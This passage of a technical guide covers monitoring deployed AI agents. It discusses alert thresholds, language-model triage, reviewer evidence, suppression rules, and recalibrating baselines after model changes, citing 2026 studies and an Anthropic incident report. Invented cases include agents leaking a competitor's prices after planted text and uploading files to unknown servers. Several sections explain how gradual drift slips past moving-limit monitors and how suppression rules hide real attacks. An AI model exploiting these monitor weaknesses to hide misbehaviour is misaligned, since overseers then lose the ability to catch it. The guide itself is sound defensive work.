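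The system now processes about 18,000 trajectories a day and flags fewer than 0.2%, or at most 36. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 561 false alerts, because the two versions count different things over different periods. Three flagged people, one of them a real case, are also too few to estimate precision well, since the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 91%.

### Classic detectors and language-model triage on the same data

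The November 2026 study *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, whose risk formula appeared in the section on grouping alerts, ran both stages on the same artificial data. The data simulate a company with 200 people, 23 services and 415,040 log events a day, with 26 types of attack planted among harmless activity that resembles them. The attackers are compromised accounts, services and programs rather than AI agents, so the results apply to AI agents only by analogy.

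The next table gives averages over ten simulated periods. The last column uses the threshold that, in hindsight, performed best while producing at most ten false alerts a day.

| First stage | False alerts a day | Attacks found | Found within 10 false alerts a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patterns for single events | 4,640 | 73% | 0% |
| Correlation rules | 4,310 | 69% | 0% |
| Unusual event sequences | 14,000 | 58% | 4% |
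| Behaviour baselines | 317 | 56% | 7% |
| Isolation Forest | 270 | 36% | 3% |
| Accumulated risk | 290 | 62% | 10% |
| Accumulated risk, stronger discount | 30 | 62% | 49% |
| Correlation rules with exceptions | 62 | 60% | 52% |
| Stronger discount, with those rules | 11 | 63% | 63% |

The classic detectors find many attacks but produce so many false alerts that the attacks are hard to spot. The stronger discount divides an alert's score by 1 + f/10, where f is the number of times a day its rule goes off. A rule with 1,000 alerts a day keeps about 1/100 of its score, compared with 1/8 under the earlier formula. This change alone cut false alerts by 90% without losing attacks.

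In the second stage, Google's language models read the alerts from the accumulated risk score with the stronger discount. The first stage had found 39 of 73 attacks in this separate two-day test.

| Second stage | False alerts a day | Attacks left, of 39 | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 39 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite (small model) | 2.7 | 22 | $0.20 |
| Flash-lite with limits on what it may close | 7.3 | 28 | $0.14 |
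| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 27 | $1.99 |
| Gemini 4, with rare, severe signals going straight to people | 2.0 | 30 | $1.52 |
| Gemini 4 with search tools | 9.3 | 30 | $2.91 |

Gemini 4 kept 10% of the false alerts and 69% of the detected attacks, which is much worse than the 5% and 90% in the earlier example. At these rates, the company would be left with about 100 false alerts and 5.5 real ones a day if it used the bell-curve detector at its 1% setting. Without a second stage, it could raise the detector's threshold until it gave 100 false alerts a day, and it would still catch 5.3 attacks. A second stage that loses this many attacks may add almost nothing, so the company should always compare it with a stricter threshold.

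In the study's recommended system, high-risk alerts go straight to people, and the model can close other alerts only if it states a confidence of at least 0.9. Over three simulated periods, this reduced false alerts from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without dismissing any of the 127 detected attacks, although only 25 of those depended on the model's verdict. Over three new periods, the model dismissed four attacks.

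Model calls cost $0.0008 to $0.009 each and took 0.9 to 6.1 seconds. At those prices, reading 1,000 flagged sessions a day would cost the company $1 to $9, and reading all 100,000 would cost $80 to $900. Long agent traces would cost more, since each call in the study covered at most 25 events.

The simulation favours detectors because its logs are complete and each two-day test contains about 49 attacks a day. On a set of real login records, the systems found the intruders only once while raising no more than 100 false alerts a day.

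### What a reviewer needs

To judge an alert, a reviewer has to know what somebody asked the agent to do, whether the agent and its user had permission, and what actually happened. Snowflake lists almost the same items, along with who owns the agent. For three of the invented cases so far, the evidence might look like this:

| Case | Request | Authorisation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 calls in an hour | Check a year's invoices | May read all invoices | Read invoices, sent nothing out |
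| Invoice 4471 | Tell Northgate whether the company has paid | May read all supplier contracts | Sent a competitor's prices to Northgate |
| Agent support-12 | Answer one customer's question | May read one customer at a time | Uploaded a file to an unknown server |

In the invoice case, the agent was allowed to read both contracts, so a reviewer who checked only permissions would clear it. The leak becomes obvious only when the reviewer compares the user's request with the effect of the agent's actions. The reviewer should get the request from the system where the user made it, because planted text in the trace can look like an instruction from the user.

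A language model needs this context too. In the November study, removing the tables that link people to devices and services cut the share of attacks that the small model kept during triage from 30% to 21%, without reducing false alerts. A model with search tools may still miss the right evidence. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), which tests models that investigate security alerts, cites earlier findings that models often fail to correct unsupported conclusions when they check their own work.

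Reviewers also need a third choice besides "harmful" and "harmless". Snowflake lets them ask for more context, requires a reason for every verdict and keeps old verdicts when someone adds a new one. With only two choices, reviewers would have had to guess on the 26 unresolved sessions, and those guesses would have gone into the data used to adjust the detector.

### Feeding verdicts back into the threshold

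The company can group the verdicts by anomaly score and calculate the share of harmful sessions in each group. With the bell-curve detector and a threshold of 3.35, four weeks of reviews would give roughly these results:

| Score | Reviews | Harmful | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3.72 | 361 | 81 | 22% |
| 3.35 to 3.72 | 890 | 38 | 4% |

Under the earlier cost estimates, an alert is worth reviewing if the probability of harm is at least 1.1%. About 4% of the alerts in the lower group are real, so the company should keep reviewing them. If that share fell below 1.1%, the company should raise the threshold. A manager who looked only at precision might raise it to about 4.1, where nearly half the alerts are real but the detector catches only 1.7 of the ten harmful sessions a day.

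The same mistake can enter automatic tuning. Zhang and colleagues had a language model revise the rules and instructions after seeing missed attacks and false alarms. They kept changes that improved a score equal to the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, with a small penalty for cost. This score gives a percentage point of either rate equal weight. For the company, a one-point rise in the true-positive rate catches one more harmful session every ten days, while a one-point rise in the false-positive rate adds 1,000 false alarms a day.

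Tuning can also fit the reviewed cases too closely. On the runs used for tuning, the share of unsafe runs flagged rose from 47.5% to 95.0%, while false positives rose only from 5.0% to 7.5%. On a separate validation set, false positives doubled from 12.1% to 24.2%, but on the final test they fell. The validation and test sets contained only 33 and 68 safe runs, so chance could explain much of the difference. The company should test every change on reviews that the tuning didn't use.

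In another example, from the November study, a small model learned triage from rewards. It earned 1 point for closing a false alert, lost 1 for closing a real one and earned half a point for sending a real one to review. Closing an alert therefore earns more on average than sending it to review whenever the probability of an attack is below 40%, far above the company's 1.1%. For attack types absent from training, the share of alerts that the model wrongly closed rose from 36% to between 43% and 86%. The study suggests that the rewards caused this but couldn't test it directly.

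### Learning from sessions that raised no alert

Reviewers read only what the detector flags, so every confirmed attack in their records is one that raised an alert. If the company calculated its true-positive rate from these records, it would get 100% instead of the real 43%. A classifier trained on these records would learn to recognise attacks like those the detector already catches.

The company can estimate how many attacks the detector misses by reviewing a random sample of unflagged sessions and weighting the results. About 960 sessions a day score between 2.33 and 3.35, just below the threshold. If reviewers read ten of these each day, they should find three or four attacks in 90 days. Each one represents about 96 sessions, so the company has missed roughly 330 attacks in this range, compared with the 387 found through alerts over the same period. The estimate is rough, because three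 finds would be consistent with anything from about 60 to 840 missed attacks. It also leaves out attacks that score below 2.33.

Other sources can reveal what the detector misses. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's monitor read tens of millions of internal coding sessions in five months and flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. But employees can report only what they notice. Snowflake had three models read every trace, including those its system considered harmless, and sent disagreements to human reviewers. This check can still miss attacks that fool all three models, which could happen often if the models' errors overlap as much as those Hossain and colleagues measured.

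### Suppression rules and alarm fatigue

When the same harmless activity keeps raising alerts, reviewers often add a suppression rule, which makes the detector ignore it. After the quarter-end rush, for example, the company might stop alerting on high call counts from finance agents. If one of those agents gets stuck in a loop two months later and makes too many calls, the rule will suppress that alert too.

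In *The Exclusion Ratchet*, Dhananjeyan and Kumaran (2026) studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of security detection rules. Its maintainers added exceptions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. About 87% of exceptions were still in force after three years, and they lasted just as long when the collection had no other rule for that type of attack. An exception solves an immediate problem when it is added, but somebody has to remember why it exists in order to remove it. These are shared public rules, so a company's own exceptions might follow a different pattern.

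In the November study, learned exceptions reduced the correlation rules' false alerts from 4,310 to 62 a day, while the share of attacks found fell only from 69% to 60%. However, the tuned rules found 85% of attacks of types that existed during tuning, but only 22% of attacks of newer types. Part of that gap probably comes from the rules themselves rather than the exceptions, because the rules also predate the new attacks.

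A safer exception for the finance agents would name the agent, the task, the highest expected call count and an end date. It should rely on facts that an attacker can't easily change, such as an approved job number in the scheduling system, rather than a phrase in the request. In SigmaHQ, 64% of the exceptions based on file paths would apply to any ordinary program that used the right file name. The company should also keep recording the scores of suppressed sessions and rerun its planted attacks whenever somebody adds an exception.

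Without exceptions for legitimate activity, a detector can raise so many alerts that reviewers miss real attacks. Dhananjeyan and Kumaran cite a security centre that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Of these, 0.01% were real attacks, and 49% correctly identified the activity they were meant to detect, but that activity had a business reason. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* defines alert fatigue as the state in which the share of alerts left without a decision, the false-positive rate or the decline in the quality of decisions exceeds what the organisation can tolerate.

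Lowering the threshold can mean that reviewers catch fewer attacks, because the extra alerts tire them. Suppose they recognise 90% of the flagged harmful sessions when they get 44 alerts a day, but only 70% when they get 105. At a threshold of 3.35, which produces 44 alerts a day, the detector flags 4.3 harmful sessions and the reviewers recognise 3.9. At 3.09, which produces 105 alerts, it flags 5.3 and they recognise only 3.7. To find the alert volume at which catches start to fall, the company can mix planted harmful sessions into the normal queue and compare how many of them the reviewers wrongly dismiss on quiet and busy days.

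## Updating the baseline when agents change

A baseline describes how agents behaved while the company was collecting the data. Suppose a new language model lets the 200-call agent do the same work with 150 calls an hour. With the old limits of 140 and 260, about 31% of its normal hours would raise a false alarm. An hour with 250 calls would raise no alarm, even though it would be five standard deviations above the new average.

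### What changes normal behaviour

| Change | Possible effect on the metrics | Does the company know about it? |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | More or fewer calls, different errors | Only if the provider announces it |
| New prompt or settings | Shorter answers, less reasoning | Yes for its own prompts, not always for a supplier's |
| New or updated tool | First uses of a tool, extra calls | Usually |
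| New mix of tasks | Averages move, although the agent does each task as before | Often not |
| Growing memory | Fewer searches, longer inputs | Rarely, since nobody decides on it |

A model can change in many ways while its name stays the same. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists further training, storing its parameters at lower precision, training a smaller model to imitate it, and editing its hidden instructions.

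Suppose the 200-call agent spends 80% of its hours on queries, averaging 195 calls, and 20% on audits, averaging 220. If the task mix changes to 20% queries and 80% audits, its overall average rises to 215, but separate baselines for queries and audits stay the same.

An agent's behaviour can change within a single session as text accumulates. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, three models tracked quantities such as budgets and stock levels over 100 turns. When the models saw the whole conversation, their accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20. It fell even when the questions stayed easy. On those questions, the models still got 82% to 86% right after turn 20 if a program replaced the transcript with a correct summary. A baseline built from the full conversations would treat this drop in accuracy as normal.

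A change on the user's side can also break a detector. Naagarajan and Streif replaced the language model that played the customer in their tests but kept the same agent. The AUROC of their text-based detector dropped from 0.805 to 0.547, while that of a detector that read the agent's internal activity rose from 0.781 to 0.810.

### Planned changes

If the company makes the change itself, it can prepare for the shift:

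1. Record what changed, when, and for which agents.
2. Run the old and new versions on the same reference tasks.
3. Give the new version to a random tenth of the agents, and keep the fixed rules running.
4. Check the new sessions for attacks, then use them to build a new baseline and threshold.
5. Keep the old baseline for comparison.

Fifty of the 500 agents together produce 10,000 sessions a day, so it takes ten days to collect the 100,000 harmless sessions suggested earlier for a precise threshold. In the meantime, a new agent's baseline can start from its peers' data, as described in the section on baselines.

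*Recursive Governance* (2026) goes further, requiring the company to suspend an agent when a new model version arrives, discard its baseline, and build and validate a new one before the agent resumes. The paper argues that an outdated baseline gives either false alarms or false confidence. That is sound, but the paper doesn't test the proposal, and suspending every agent at each model release would be expensive. A gradual rollout offers much of the same protection if a few agents can safely run under closer supervision.

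Some evidence suggests that recalibrating the baseline can help. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, tested detectors for industrial control systems, the computers that run plants such as waterworks. On recordings from a water treatment test plant, updating the baseline raised one detector's AUROC from 0.848 to 0.921, but the other four didn't improve.

A detector's threshold can fail much more badly than its ranking, which AUROC measures. For the same plant, Shi and colleagues set thresholds to flag 1% of normal readings, but four of the five detectors later flagged 78% to 80% of normal readings. Three of those four still ranked attacks fairly well, with AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.85. A company that checked only AUROC after an update would miss this problem.

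### Unannounced changes

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap way to look for hidden changes. The researchers sent fixed prompts to 189 model services from ten providers every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of a single output token. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 services. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with published parameters, which users might expect to be the most stable. Two of the providers they contacted declined to share details, so the number of real changes is uncertain.

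Changes in the software around a model can matter just as much. In spring 2026, users complained that Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. The agent became forgetful and repetitive and made odd choices of tools.
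- On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep answers short, which hurt the quality of the code.

Anthropic had told users about the lower reasoning setting, but the bug was unintended. A customer who logged only model versions would have had no record of any of the three changes. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like an inconsistent decline. Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the early complaints from normal variation in user feedback.

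Comparing agents helps narrow down the cause of a shift, as it does with shared software updates. If behaviour shifts only in agents that use one model, the likely cause is that model or its provider. The old baseline should stay in place until someone has found the cause, because if an attack caused the shift, recalibrating would make the attack look normal.

### Fixed and moving limits

A baseline can update itself instead of being recalibrated by hand. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* compares the two approaches in a simulation. Five agents, each a language model with a database of questions and answers, repeatedly ask one another questions and store the replies. The correct answers to 40 of the 50 questions never change. Each of the other ten answers has a 4% chance of changing at every step, so the agents have to keep learning. Agents that kept their original answers fell to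 about 20% accuracy on the changing questions, no better than guessing.

The researchers reduced the whole group's behaviour at each step t to one number, S, and put it on a Shewhart chart, with limits k standard deviations from the average:

limits at time t = μₜ ± k × σₜ

Here μₜ and σₜ are the average and standard deviation of S over a window of earlier steps, and the two approaches differ only in that window:

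fixed limits: steps 1 to T₀, for every later t

moving limits: steps t − w to t − 1

In the experiment, the fixed limits came from steps 100 to 300. The group's readings then drifted below the lower limit and caused repeated alarms, although the agents were only learning new answers. Limits recalculated from the latest 200 steps followed the drift, and most readings stayed inside them.

The researchers also had one agent start giving a planted reply in place of real answers. The moving limits detected the change when it was abrupt, but when it was gradual enough, the limits shifted with it and the other agents became less accurate without a clear alarm.

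A moving baseline eventually drops the data from before a change. If an agent that usually makes 200 calls rises to 220 and stays there, a four-week moving average will reach about 220 after four weeks, and the new level will then score zero. A CUSUM has the same weakness if it takes its average from recent data, but with a fixed average it keeps adding up harmless drift.

The paper proves that moving limits have this weakness, but the proof assumes, among other things, that readings are independent and come from a stable distribution. The paper's simulation doesn't meet that condition. It is also conjectured in the paper, but not proved, that every monitor faces the same trade-off between tolerating legitimate learning and detecting harmful drift.

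The simulation has other limits. To repeat each scenario 100 times at a reasonable cost, the researchers replaced the language model with a simple program that looks up stored answers and sometimes passes on the planted reply. The program behaved much like the model in a side-by-side comparison, but the measured alarm rates come from the program. The simulated agents also don't plan or use tools. The basic argument about forgetting doesn't depend on these details, but the simulation can't show how quickly a company's own agents would drift.

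### Running both baselines together

Suppose the agent that averages 200 calls an hour makes two more calls an hour each week. The average of the last four weeks lags about two weeks behind, so a typical hour is only four calls, or 0.2 standard deviations, above it. After half a year, a typical hour is 52 calls, or 2.6 standard deviations, above the original baseline.

The company can run both baselines and track the gap between them. If it orders a review when the gap reaches 20 calls, the review comes in week 12. The gap can't show whether the growth is harmless, but the review ensures that someone considers this before the original baseline is forgotten.

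In *From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026), comparing an agent's behaviour with a fixed snapshot of its early behaviour revealed gradual drift that a rule checker missed completely. In one simulated run, the share of calls to low-risk tools fell from 72% to 26%, though the agent broke no rules. This supports keeping a fixed baseline alongside the rules, but the work has a single author and mostly uses simulated agents.

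Shi and colleagues used 15 combinations of detectors and industrial datasets to test when to update the baseline. They measured how far typical readings had moved from the original baseline and updated it only if that distance was more than ten times the distance expected for normal data.

| Policy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Never update | 0.751 |
| Always update | 0.759 |
| Update only when the check recommends it | 0.809 |

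Updating the baseline made results worse in all eight combinations where the check indicated no update. In the worst case, AUROC fell from 0.887 to 0.518. Updating improved results in four of the seven combinations where the check indicated an update.

The check read each whole recording before deciding, which a live monitor can't do. It also transferred poorly to a dataset of short industrial batches, where only 5 of 17 recommended updates helped. A long attack can also push readings away from the baseline, so the check could recommend an update that adds the attack to the baseline. Shi and colleagues had paused updates while alarms were frequent, but some attacks still entered the baseline.

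### Speed limits and human approval

A limit on how fast the baseline may move gives people more time to notice a change. The spacecraft method mentioned earlier, for example, lets its threshold change by at most 5% from one window to the next. But a limit on each step doesn't limit the total, since 15 increases of 5% more than double the threshold. It makes more sense to also cap total drift from the original baseline and require a person's approval to exceed that cap. None of the studies described here tests either kind of limit on agents.

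Approving every update would be too much work. If each of the 500 agents updated its baseline weekly, the company would have 500 updates to approve, and it can review only 350 alerts a week. People could instead approve only updates that exceed the cap or add a new outside destination. They should read some of the traces behind each of these updates, because a chart of slowly rising calls looks much the same whether the cause is business growth or gradual theft.

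*Nautilus Compass* (2026) combines human judgement with an automatic check. Users mark its drift alerts as right or wrong, and the software proposes new reference examples and runs the old and new sets through the same evaluation. The paper leaves a user study for later. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) similarly proposes automatic checks followed by a review, with the checks blocking any model update that falls below set standards. Both designs are sensible, but neither paper provides evidence that people reliably reject harmful updates.

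### Reference tasks at regular intervals

A company can also give its agents the same tasks every week. Since the tasks don't change, a new mix of real work can't explain a change in the results. *RADE* (2026) recommends testing each update on a permanent set of tasks and a fresh set, and calculating

D = probability that the old and new versions choose different outcomes for the same request

The outcome could be answering, refusing, passing the request to a person or approving an action. A high D shows which requests to inspect, though the change may be an improvement. D doesn't measure changes in the content of an answer, so the agent that emails a competitor's prices to Northgate still counts as answering.

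Language models give varying results even when nothing has changed, so the company needs to measure that variation first. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 2023 models in which repeated runs of the same version gave different results 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. At 7%, about 14 of 200 reference tasks would change outcome by chance, and a three-sigma limit would be about 25.

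Detecting small changes takes many more runs. Anthropic found the harm from the instruction to keep answers short only after it used a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop. To detect a fall in success from 80% to 77% with 80% power and a 5% false-alarm rate, a company would need about 2,300 independent runs before the change and 2,300 after it. Comparing results on the same tasks before and after can reduce that number.

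The tasks also have to resemble real use. The bug in Claude Code affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a test that always starts a new session would never trigger it. Anthropic now plans broader tests for every change to the agent's instructions, as well as waiting periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce quality.

For agents with memory, the company could run each task twice, once with an empty memory and once with a copy of the current one. If only the results with the current memory have changed, the cause is probably something the agent has stored.

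### Thresholds developed on another model

A company that switches models may want to keep its old detection rules and thresholds. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* tested this by developing rules on GPT-4o-mini and applying them unchanged to two other models. Each model had 18 conversations in which the questions became harder partway through and 12 in which they did not. A program supplied a correct summary at each turn, which removed the collapse described earlier.

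| Rule | Model | Changes detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on accuracy | Llama-3 70B | 6 of 18 | – |
| CUSUM on accuracy | Gemma 3 12B | 1 of 18 | – |
| Limit on logical coherence | Llama-3 70B | 11 of 18 | 6 of 12 |
| Limit on logical coherence | Gemma 3 12B | 16 of 18 | 3 of 12 |

On Llama, the coherence rule went off almost as often in unchanged conversations as in changed ones. On Gemma it distinguished the two better, but still gave false alarms in a quarter of unchanged conversations.

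The failure occurred partly because the CUSUM couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40, although some changes began at turn 34. In a later analysis without that delay, a CUSUM with thresholds set on GPT-4o-mini detected 14 of 18 changes on Llama. But it gave false alarms in 3 of 12 unchanged Llama conversations, compared with none of 12 on GPT-4o-mini.

A single conversation also contains little evidence of a change. In simulations, accuracy had to drop by about 50 percentage points for the detectors to catch 80% of changes within 33 turns, while the real drops were 10 to 30 points. Pooling six conversations reduced the necessary drop to 20 points, and pooling 18 reduced it to 10. After changing models, the company should therefore pool sessions from many agents and set new thresholds using the new model's own harmless sessions.

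### Has the agent changed, or the model that scores it?

If a language model scores the agents' sessions, a fall in the scores could mean that the agents have become worse or that the scoring model has become stricter. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a possible change in a scoring model. An experiment with GPT-4o as the evaluator found a strong effect in eight runs in May 2026 and none in eight runs in June, with the same protocol and dated model name. The paper attributes the difference to a silent update by the provider. That is plausible, but a software fault could also produce results of exactly zero in all eight June runs.

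Li distinguishes between the two explanations using the fixed, human-graded items described earlier, which he calls anchors. A monitor tracks the gap between the scoring model's latest score for an anchor and the human score. The anchors and their human scores never change, so a lasting change in the gap must come from the scoring model.

Suppose the agents' average score falls from 0.80 to 0.70. The scoring model's scores on the anchors used to average 0.02 above the human scores and now average 0.07 below them. The model has become stricter by about 0.09, which could account for most of the fall. The company shouldn't add 0.09 to every score, because the model may have become stricter about some tasks than others. Instead, the company can rescore a sample of old sessions with the current model and build a new baseline from those scores.

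Li runs this monitor, an e-process like the one described earlier, next to a main monitor that watches for falling quality. A waiting period, W, gives the anchors time to respond:

- If neither monitor raises an alarm, the verdict is no change.
- If the anchor monitor raises an alarm before the main monitor, or at most W items after it, the verdict is that the scoring model changed.
- If only the main monitor raises an alarm, or the anchor monitor's alarm comes later than that, the verdict is that the system changed.

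Li tested the rule on two real changes to the scoring model. In one, the switch to a more lenient version described earlier, the rule never identified the system as the cause, but this is partly because the main monitor reacts only to falling scores.

A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it lowered the scores and could set off the main monitor too. On assistant responses, the rule wrongly attributed the drop to the system in 29 of 120 runs with a waiting period of 50 items, and in 10 of 120 with a waiting period of 300. On summaries, where the new prompt lowered scores more, the rule was right in all 120 runs with the 300-item wait.

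With too few anchors, the verdict can be wrong more often than right. In a test with an artificial change in the scoring model, Li used 50 anchors instead of 200 and rescored one for every 20 ordinary items instead of every five. The rule wrongly attributed the change to the system in 48 of 60 runs, because the main monitor used scores from the changed model and raised its alarm long before the anchors had provided enough evidence.

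If the scoring model and the agents change at the same time, the rule identifies only the scoring model as the cause, so the company should check the agents again after correcting the scores. Anchors can also fail to reveal a change that affects only one kind of task, so they should cover all the main kinds. People have to rescore the anchors when they go out of date, for example after the company changes its policy on what agents may send to suppliers.
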